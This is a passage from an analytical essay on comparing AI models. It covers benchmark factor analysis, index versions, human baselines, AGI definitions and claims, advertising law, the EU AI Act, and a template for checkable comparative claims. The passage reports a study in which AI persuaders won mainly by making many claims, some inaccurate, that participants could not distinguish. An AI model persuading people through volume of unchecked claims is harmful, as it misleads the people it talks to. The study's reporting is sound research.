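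But a factor that explains 80% of the variation across a whole leaderboard may explain very little of the difference between two rivals at the top. Suppose model $m$'s standardised score on benchmark $b$ is

$$z_{m,b} = \sqrt{0.8}\; g_m + \sqrt{0.2}\; s_{m,b}$$

where $g_m$ is the model's general ability, $s_{m,b}$ is its particular strength on that benchmark, and both are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If A is 2 standard deviations ahead of B in general ability, it has a 99.8% chance of leading on any given benchmark. If it is only 0.1 ahead, the chance is 56%, and each model will almost certainly lead somewhere.

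The choice of models affects the percentage as well. If we keep only models whose general ability varies a fifth as much, with the same variation in particular strengths, the general factor's share falls from 80% to about 14%:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2^2}{0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2} \approx 0.14$$

A high share therefore results partly from including weak and old models along with the best ones. Zhu found that a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting the scores for release date reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this reduction is very uncertain, and its confidence interval includes zero. Zhu points out that the adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models are better. But a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month needs to know about the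 differences that remain after the adjustment.

Critics also question what the factor represents. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats it as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, and proposes more basic cognitive tasks instead. The choice of benchmarks matters. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on HumanEval, which tests programming, and MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult general knowledge, had a correlation of only 0.04. That figure is very imprecise because it comes from so few models, but it is a reason not to assume that every ability follows the average.

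Smaller patterns can remain even where one factor fits well. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single general factor, but found that models that did better than expected on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, tended to do worse than expected on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Kearns found no single dominant factor, and neither did an earlier study that Kearns reviews. That study found three factors among 29 models, and the largest, comprehension, explained 33% of the variation that the tests shared.

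The number of factors found depends on the method. Zhu ran a test, chosen in advance, for a separate "economic" factor covering benchmarks of paid or practical work, and found no such factor. Yet describing the models with three factors predicted those benchmarks slightly better than the average did, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. The three factors predicted better with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Zhu concludes that a leaderboard should report the separate results as well as an index.

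I think the evidence supports a single ranking for models that are far apart, such as this year's best model and one from two years ago. For the top few models, a single ranking mostly reflects the choice of tests and weights.

### A new version of the index

Artificial Analysis runs the tests in its Intelligence Index itself with one harness, so the scores are easier to compare than figures from several companies' announcements. But a common harness doesn't determine which abilities should count. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 4.5 points on version 4.1.1 of the index, but Astra led by 8 points on version 5, probably because the tests had changed. Fable scored 65.7 on version 4.1.1 and 49 on version 5, so someone who put both scores on one chart might think the model had got much worse.

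The lead moved by 12.5 points in Astra's favour, which is a lot for a change in the mix of tests. Suppose that new tests made up half of the weight, and that Fable was still 4.5 points ahead on the old half. Astra would need a lead of 20.5 points on the new half to be 8 points ahead overall. Two models can differ by that much on particular tests, so the ranking could reverse without an error in either version.

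Artificial Analysis has good reasons to update its index, since some old tests turn out to be faulty and others become too easy to distinguish the best models. An evaluator can run the old and new versions on the same models for a while and publish both results, so that readers can tell how much of a change in score comes from the models and how much from the index.

If the old version was a worse test, we should follow the new one and say Astra is ahead. But if both versions are reasonable ways to balance a model's abilities, there is no definite answer to whether Astra or Fable 5.1 is more capable, and a headline about which model leads the index should include the version number.

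## Comparing models with people

Companies and journalists also compare models with people, using phrases such as "human-level", "better than experts" and "superhuman". GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are specific systems, but "humans" could mean almost anyone. In Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked "Which humans?" and "Smarter at what?" about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans".

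A human baseline measures how well people do on the tasks a model attempts. Whoever collects one has to choose the people and the conditions, then decide which human result the model has to beat.

### Which people, under which conditions

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as broadly capable as a person.) That seems sensible for logic puzzles, but it sets a very low bar for specialised skills. Hardly anyone in such a sample could translate from Hungarian into Korean, so even a bad machine translator would be far above "human level". A publisher would want to compare the machine with professional translators.

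The baseline also depends on how hard people try. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, reports that 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. ARC Prize paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one 8.1, so some people may have failed because they gave up, which would be reasonable if they expected to earn the next $5 faster on another game. A bigger bonus for finishing hard games might have improved the human results.

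*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and models the same instructions, answer format and tools. In one ARC Prize experiment, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers and planning software for individual games. The human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats Astra's results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

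### The average person, the best person or everyone together

On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, test-takers averaged 60%, but every puzzle was solved by at least two people. The current models in OpenAI's table score far above that average, with Astra at 95.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.0%. Both still score below people as a group, who have solved the puzzles that each model failed.

A group's score depends on its size. If each person has a probability $p$ of solving a task, and their results are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ people solves it is

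$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that 407 people made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles, of which 62% succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 62% chance of success, the chance that at least one person solved a given puzzle would be 86% for two people, 99% for five and 99.99% for ten. Real groups improve more slowly because some puzzles are hard for everyone. *H-ARC* (2024) found that 98.8% of the tasks in the original version of ARC were solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried each task, with three attempts per person.

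*H-ARC* concludes that human intelligence is in principle capable of solving any ARC task. The result is good evidence that people can solve these tasks, but it doesn't show that any one person could solve them all. The participants together also had about thirty attempts at each task, so a model that gets only one or two is at a disadvantage.

"The median person" can be ambiguous too. ARC-AGI-3's baseline is the median number of actions among players who completed a level, so it excludes everyone who failed. If 60% of players complete a level, half of them, or 30% of all players, do at least as well as the baseline, and a model that matches it is ahead of about 70% of the people who tried. With ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".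 That is fair if parity means matching the typical successful player, but it leaves open how Astra compares with the best players.

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented for reliable comparisons between people and AI. They published a checklist for improving baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has similar requirements. A developer should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and describe what it used instead.

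### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives most of these details. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in agreement compared with a control group, which chatted with an AI about something non-political. There were ten policy positions, and the debaters among the human persuaders voted on which ones to use.

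| Human persuaders | How the researchers found them | Pay per hour | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | UK-representative sample of online workers | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A UK fundraising firm | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

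All groups except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also did about eight hours of paid research beforehand. "AI" here is an average over several models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all prompted to persuade by providing information.

The AI beat every group, but its lead over random laypeople was nearly twice its lead over elite debaters. Job titles also predicted skill at this task poorly. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did no better than the amateurs who had advanced through the tournament.

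The evidence about the best individual persuaders is weaker. The highest of the 318 individual estimates was 4 points below the AI's average. But most people had only about ten to twenty-five conversations, so the statistical model pulled their estimates towards their group's average. Without that adjustment, three people were significantly ahead of the AI at the 5% level. If all 318 had been exactly as good as the AI, chance would have produced about 16 such results. So there is no sign that any of them was more persuasive than the AI, but the experiment wasn't designed to find the most persuasive person in the world.

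For the second experiment, 43 debaters returned and trained for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its prompt, and see what it would have written in their place. Their deficit relative to the AI's results in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. Their own improvement of 1.0 point wasn't statistically significant.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from -1.7 to 1.6. Anyone who had decided in advance that differences under 2 points don't matter could call this a match.

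Which result to quote depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether the AI argues better message for message should look at the tie, because slow typing is a limit on performance of the kind Firestone wanted fair comparisons to allow for. A campaign choosing between software and staff should look at the full-speed result, because speed is part of what it would be buying.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down, but slowing it also shortened its messages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. Across 13 conditions, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. "More persuasive" therefore doesn't mean "better at informing people", and participants were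 largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers whose firm had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise, because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, and it may not hold for large donations.

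All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, and the participants had signed up for paid online studies. People might do better face to face or with an audience that already trusts them, and experienced politicians or salespeople might do better than the groups in the table. The interface disabled copying and pasting, which kept AI-generated text out of the human messages but stopped people from using prepared answers.

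Both effects also mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI ahead by 1.5 points.

### General intelligence as a human standard

Definitions of AGI usually set a threshold by comparing systems with people, so they involve the same choices. Morris and colleagues proposed an influential scale in 2023. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) explains that the scale rates a system's performance separately from its generality, the range of tasks it can do. The performance levels are Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives the thresholds for Competent, Expert and Virtuoso as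 the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults.

The word "skilled" solves the problem with Hungarian and Korean by limiting a translator's comparison to other translators. The scale puts the chess computer Deep Blue at Virtuoso level, but only as a narrow system. To call a system a "Competent AGI", we would still have to decide which tasks count and how many it must do well.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests AI systems with adapted versions of the tests psychologists use on people, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, and combines the results into a score from 0% to 100%. The systems tested in 2025 fell short because, despite having a great deal of knowledge, they had serious deficits, especially in storing long-term memories. According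 to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition is precise about which people it means but doesn't specify whether success in response to a prompt is enough.

How much a single deficit lowers the score depends on the aggregation rule. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as being adequate in every domain, and compares models using different exponents $p$ in a generalised mean:

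$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and lower values of $p$ penalise weaknesses more. Suppose a model scores 100% in nine domains and 10% in memory, while a person scores 80% in all ten. The person gets 80% whatever the exponent. The model gets 91% with $p = 1$ but only 53% with $p = -1$, so the exponent determines which of them scores higher.

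The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is much more demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median estimate of the year is 2050.

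Specifying "labour" in the cost condition makes a big difference. ARC Prize calculates that its human participants cost about $12.78 per game before bonuses, or 0.067 cents if we count only the energy their brains used, priced as electricity. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second.

### Does Astra qualify?

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing about Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no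 definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

The answer depends on the definition:

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Unclear, since it doesn't specify which humans or how to measure "most" |
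| ARC Prize: able to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can" | Not shown, since ARC-AGI-3 covers only a small part of "any skill" |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Arguable, depending on the list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult | Not shown without the full set of tests, including memory |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Almost certainly not |

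The last verdict is the safest because Astra completes only 41.4% of the routine workflows in AutomationBench. We would need human scores on the same workflows to be sure, but the best professionals are very unlikely to do worse.

Some of the dispute is about facts. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age he was very confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. People can test this by giving the same simple tasks to Astra and to eight-year-olds. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus judges Astra by ten criteria he drew up with Miles Brundage, and thinks it might meet one or two. Someone who thinks Astra meets eight by the same criteria disagrees with him about what it can do.

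Brockman's view also has testable consequences. Months before Astra's release, he predicted AGI that would still be "jagged" but would meet a minimum standard on almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer (R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*). If Astra often fails at ordinary computer tasks that most office workers can do, it doesn't meet that standard.

Much of the disagreement between Huang and Marcus seems to be about the word "AGI". Before Astra came out, Huang had already said that AGI existed. R&D World reports that his working definition then was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. If AGI had already arrived by that definition, it couldn't also have arrived with Astra, so Huang had either changed the definition or repeated an old claim. Marcus accepted early on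 that multiple reports suggested Astra was "a genuine advance", according to a post quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*. If we applied the test for verbal disputes and asked both men what Astra will be able to do at work next month, their answers might be closer than their headlines.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts too. Marcus helped develop the "well-educated adult" definition but judged Astra by his ten criteria, several of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage published those criteria as part of a bet at the end of 2024, so Marcus didn't invent them to exclude Astra. But he had two definitions to choose from, and his verdict would be clearer if he applied both.

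OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agrees, but says the term still matters to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. An investor who pays more because "AGI has arrived" has a practical reason to ask which definition the speaker is using, even if nobody disputes the test results.

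## Wording a claim so that others can check it

Courts and regulators have to reach a decision even when it is unclear what a company means by "AGI". Courts, regulators and forecasting platforms have therefore had to work out when a comparison is definite enough to be true or false. People who write claims about AI models can borrow some of their methods.

### Boasts and facts in advertising

Under American law, a competitor can win a false-advertising case over a claim that is specific and measurable enough to prove false, but not over "puffery". Courts use that term for an exaggeration that no reasonable buyer would rely on, or a claim of superiority so vague that it only expresses an opinion.

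The surrounding text can turn a boast into a claim of fact. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, but became a misleading statement of fact in advertisements that compared Papa John's sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't shown that the statement affected what customers bought.

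AI companies often put a boast next to a test result too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls that model "the best model in the world for coding, agents, and computer use" and soon afterwards "state-of-the-art on tests of real-world software engineering". The second claim can be true or false once we know which tests and rivals Anthropic means. The first is probably puffery on its own, but a reader who sees both could reasonably take it as a summary of the results. The American rule also gives writers a useful test, because a sentence that a company's lawyers could defend as puffery isn't definite enough for others to check.

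Under Article 4 of EU Directive 2006/114/EC, an advertisement that compares a product with a competitor's must not mislead. It must compare products that meet the same needs or serve the same purpose, and it must objectively compare "material, relevant, verifiable and representative features". A model's speed at writing limericks is verifiable, but it isn't material to most buyers. Results on programming tests are material to a software company, but they aren't representative if the advertiser chose three tests out of twenty because its model won them.

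In *Lidl Belgium v Colruyt*, a 2006 case about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice explained what makes a comparison in an advertisement "verifiable". The advertisement doesn't have to contain every detail of the comparison, but the advertiser must tell readers where and how they can readily examine the details or have someone with the necessary skill do it for them. For a claim about a language model, a link to the settings, the harness and the results on each task would do much to meet this requirement. A developer that keeps the tasks secret to prevent contamination could let an independent evaluator run them.

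The directive's rules on comparison apply only when an advertisement identifies a competitor or its products, explicitly or by implication. Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 performs at the level of its own Fable 5.1 therefore falls outside Article 4, though general rules against misleading advertising still apply. At the same launch, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex command-line work, compared with 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An advertisement with those two figures would have to meet Article 4's conditions.

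### "The most advanced models" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" extra duties to evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model is in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

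This definition compares a model with the most advanced models, but it doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, which of their capabilities matter, or how close a model must come to "match" them. The standard also changes over time, so a model that matched the best ones in 2025 may be far behind the best a year later, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

Article 51 adds a numerical threshold. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A provider can estimate this number before training starts, without running any benchmarks. But the threshold measures the computation used in training rather than the resulting capability, so a badly trained model can pass it and a very efficient one can stay below it. The threshold also doesn't rise automatically as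 the best models improve, so the Commission has to amend it.

The Act therefore allows corrections in both directions. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, it can support this argument with actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of users. Only a few items come with numbers. For example, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Annex doesn't weight the items, so two officials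 could apply the list honestly and reach different decisions about the same model.

This is a reasonable design for a rule about models that don't exist yet. The definition describes what legislators care about, the presumption settles most cases with little effort, and an official decides the rest. Someone who writes a claim for an advertisement or a research paper has no such official, so the wording has to settle more cases.

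### Comparisons in a developer's own rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to test its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk. In its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic bases several of its conclusions on comparisons, and some are much easier to check than others:

| What the system card claims | What a reader would need to check it |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on all the cyber evaluations in the card | The results in the card, since one lower score would refute the claim |
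| It matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "on many evaluations" | A number for "many" |
| Its ability at AI research and development is "at or slightly above" that of Mythos 5.1 | A measure of this ability and a size for "slightly" |
| Anthropic's measures don't show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI | A baseline, a period, and a way to separate AI's contribution from everything else |

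The doubling contains a number but doesn't specify whether to count total output or output per researcher. Suppose a team runs 2.4 times as many experiments as a year earlier and has 1.5 times as many researchers. Its total output has more than doubled, but output per researcher has risen by a factor of only 1.6. Better chips may also account for part of the increase. The threshold compares the actual pace with the pace there would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

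METR, the outside research organisation behind the time horizon, addressed the similar but vaguer question of whether using Opus 5.5 would "dramatically" accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic (METR 2026). It had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Its findings are evidence about the model's research abilities, but they can't confirm that the acceleration was below a factor of two.

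How precise a comparison needs to be depends on the decision it supports. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*, Anthropic judged the model's biology and cybersecurity capabilities comparable to those of Mythos 5.1, and so launched it with the same protective measures as Fable 5.1. "Comparable" is precise enough for that decision, because if Opus 5.5 is actually a little weaker, the result is that some users get unnecessary refusals. If Anthropic had used the same word to justify dropping a safeguard, it would have needed to show how much stronger the model could be.

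### Criteria that have to last for years

Forecasting platforms have a different problem, because they write a question now and settle it much later. In 2020, the platform Metaculus opened a question about when the first "weakly general AI" would be publicly announced. The question didn't rely on anybody's sense of the phrase. It required a single system that could do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that judges mistake for people
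- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

These criteria are far more definite than "general AI", but two of them have become hard to check. The last Loebner contest took place in 2019 and nobody ever won the silver prize, so people who think a model has passed can still dispute what "of the type" requires. Checking the limit on SAT exams requires details of training data that developers rarely publish, so an evaluator could see a model answer every question correctly and still not know whether it meets the condition.

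Both problems come from relying on something outside the author's control. A more durable criterion would describe the Turing test itself, including the number of judges, the length of the conversations and the success rate. It would also name someone to decide what happens if the test is no longer available, and it would either exclude conditions that only the developer can check or require the developer to give an auditor access.

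### The form

A complete comparative claim specifies the systems, the ability, the tasks, the conditions, the score, the difference, the degree of certainty and how the results are combined. So that others can check it, the writer should also state what would refute the claim, what would leave it undecided, what is fixed in advance and how long it is meant to hold. The example is a plan for a new comparison of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

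| Line | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Exact versions, safeguards and fallback models | Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both with their usual safeguards and fallbacks |
| Ability | What the claim is about | Carrying out complex tasks at the command line |
| Tasks | The test, its version and any exclusions | All of Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Conditions | Harness, tools, effort, budget, number of runs | Claude Code, maximum effort, five runs per task |
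| Score | The metric, and how refusals count | Share of tasks solved, including those that a fallback model solves |
| Difference | Direction, size and unit | Opus 5.5 is at most 3 percentage points worse |
| Certainty | The interval or error rate | 95% interval for the paired difference |
| Combination | Weights or a counting rule | None, because there is only one test |
| Refuted if | The result that would make the writer withdraw the claim | The whole interval is below -3 |
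| Undecided if | The result that would settle nothing | The interval includes -3 |
| Fixed in advance | What the writer publishes before testing | All the lines above, with a date |
| Holds until | When the claim expires | Either model or the test gets a new version |

The lines for "refuted" and "undecided" need to be separate because a small test would rarely refute anything. If Opus 5.5 scored 2 points lower with an interval from -9 to 5, the claim would be undecided, and the writer should not publish it as a finding or report that the models differ. A writer who can't fill in "refuted if" should go back to the tests for emptiness described earlier.

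The form is easiest to use in this order:

1. Write the sentence you would like to publish.
2. Fill in the form, and delete every word in the sentence that doesn't correspond to a line.
3. Publish the form, or deposit it with someone outside the company.
4. Run the test, and report any departure from the plan.
5. Write the final sentence from the form, and put the most important limits in the headline as well as in the notes.

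The example claim would read, "Claude Opus 5.5 scores at most 3 points lower than Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with both at maximum effort in Claude Code." A headline needs something shorter, such as "Opus 5.5 no worse than Fable 5.1 on command-line test," which still makes clear that there was one test.

A comparison of AI models needs a rule for counting refusals, and two rows in Anthropic's own table use different ones. According to the notes on Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* product page, when Opus 5.5's safeguards intervened in Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks and Claude Opus 5 completed the ones in biology and language model development. But on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, the software company Zapier ran Opus 5.5 without fallbacks and counted every intervention as a failure. Either rule is defensible, but the fallback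 rule measures what a customer would get, while Zapier's measures what Opus 5.5 does by itself. A reader who compares the two rows without the notes will confuse these measurements.

Evaluators need to choose settings in advance for a similar reason. Most of Opus 5.5's results come from maximum effort, but Anthropic reports its Terminal-Bench 4.0 score at "xhigh", the setting just below maximum, because the model scored highest there. As with prompts, comparing each model's best result across all effort settings is fair only if the evaluator adopts that rule beforehand and gives both models the same number of tries.

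### "At the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on most work"

When Anthropic announced Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, it wrote that the model performs "at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on most work". In the same sentence, it said that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. Readers can easily miss that the performance and cost comparisons are with different models. Opus 5.5's cost advantage over Fable 5.1 is larger. In *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, Franzen (2026) calculates that Fable 5.1 costs 150% more per token, so Opus 5.5's price is 60% lower.

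Journalists changed the claim within a day. Deccan Chronicle's headline, *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 5.5, Says Delivers Performance Comparable To Fable 5.1* (2026), drops "on most work"; the article is based on a Reuters report. Free Press Journal keeps the limit but writes "most tasks", as does Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) in Portuguese. In Franzen's headline, Opus 5.5 is "beating" Fable 5.1. A buyer could have read on the same day that Opus 5.5 was as good as Fable 5.1, as good on most tasks, or better.

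A claim can be true of "most tasks" but false of "most work". Suppose a law firm spends 55% of its working hours on legal research and 15% each on programming, spreadsheets and slides. If Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 at everything except legal research, it would match Fable 5.1 on three of the firm's four kinds of task, but on only 45% of its work.

There is a decent amount of published evidence. Opus 5.5 came out ahead on all nine tests in the launch table that gave scores for both models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 66.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic gives a standard error of 2.6 points for Opus 5.5 and between 1.6 and 2 for its other models. If we treat the scores as separate samples and use the larger of these figures for Fable 5.1, we get

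$$SE = \sqrt{2.6^2 + 2.0^2} \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

and a 95% interval for the lead from about 4.2 to 17.0 points. The choice of the best effort setting probably inflates the lead somewhat, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation for all of it. Anthropic's set-up also seems sound. With it, Opus 5 scored 52.3%, close to the 51.8% on the test's public leaderboard.

GDPval-AA v2.1, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, provides the evidence closest to "work". Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* reports ratings of 1,846 for Opus 5.5 and 1,735 for Fable 5.1. If these ratings use the usual Elo scale, the 111-point gap means Opus 5.5's work should win about 65% of direct comparisons with Fable 5.1's.

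An outside ranking is of limited help. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives the model 58 points on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, first among 212 models, but that score can't be compared with Fable 5.1's scores on other versions of the index.

Anthropic's sentence could mean at least three definite things:

| Version | Precise wording | What would refute it | What the evidence shows |
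|---|---|---|---|
| Test claim | Opus 5.5 scores at least as high as Fable 5.1 on more than half of the nine tests in the launch table | Fable 5.1 is ahead on five or more | True, since Opus 5.5 is ahead on all nine |
| Match claim | On tasks like those in GDPval-AA v2.1, Opus 5.5's work wins between 45% and 55% of comparisons with Fable 5.1's | A win rate clearly outside that range | Probably false, since the ratings imply about 65% |
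| Use claim | In the kinds of work that take up more than half of customers' hours with Fable 5.1, reviewers accept Opus 5.5's results at most 3 points less often | A clearly larger shortfall in kinds of work that take up half of the hours or more | Not settled by the launch results |

The evidence supports the test claim best, but that claim covers only nine tests that Anthropic selected. The match claim fails because Opus 5.5 did better than the claim says. Calling the models level on that test is still a mistake, because a buyer might pay more for a model that wins 65% of comparisons than for one that ties, and a safety team should know that the new model is stronger.

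Anthropic probably meant the use claim, since it explained that the models differ less in real use than on the tests. According to Exame, the reasoning is that at the current level of capability, gaps between scores have become a less reliable guide to differences in use. That may well be right, but if the scores are an unreliable guide, they can't show that the models are level in use, so the claim needs another kind of evidence.

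The closest thing to such evidence is a single internal job in which both models converted HAProxy, a program that distributes internet traffic, from one programming language to another. Opus 5.5 needed 9.5 hours and Fable 5.1 needed 12. Mynavi News adds that the cost was 51% lower. Other examples from the launch, such as a customer's migration of 680,000 lines of code in under a day, don't involve Fable 5.1.

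To test the use claim properly, an evaluator could draw a random sample of jobs that customers had given to Fable 5.1, with their permission, and run both models on each. Reviewers would accept or reject the results without knowing which model produced them. If the models were equally good and disagreed on 13% of the jobs, as in the earlier example with 500 tasks, the evaluator would need about 1,130 jobs for each kind of work to have an 80% chance of showing that Opus 5.5 was at most 3 points worse. Testing five kinds would take about 5,700 jobs, which is expensive for an outside researcher but not for a company that charges customers for far more work than that every day. A margin of 5 points would reduce the total for all five kinds to about 2,000.

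Anthropic could also have given "most" a meaning without new data. Three weeks earlier, it had written in its system card for Fable 5.1 that the new model and its twin Mythos 5.1 outperform their predecessors "on most of these evaluations". That "most" refers to a list of tests in the same document, so a reader can check the claim by counting. The list's section on professional tasks has six tests, including one of legal work and one of office documents. Anthropic could have promised to report the same six for its next model and to use "most professional work" only if that model matched Fable 5.1 on at least four of them, within a stated margin.

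Counting tests also has a weakness, because the count can conflict with an overall judgement of capability. *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) counts tests for the previous Opus model. By that count, Opus 5 was the better model, but Anthropic described it as not more capable overall than Fable 5. Both statements can be true if the five tests that Opus 5 lost matter more or if it lost them by wider margins. But a company that counts tests for one model and relies on an overall judgement for the next can always choose the more convenient method, so it should use the same method for both.

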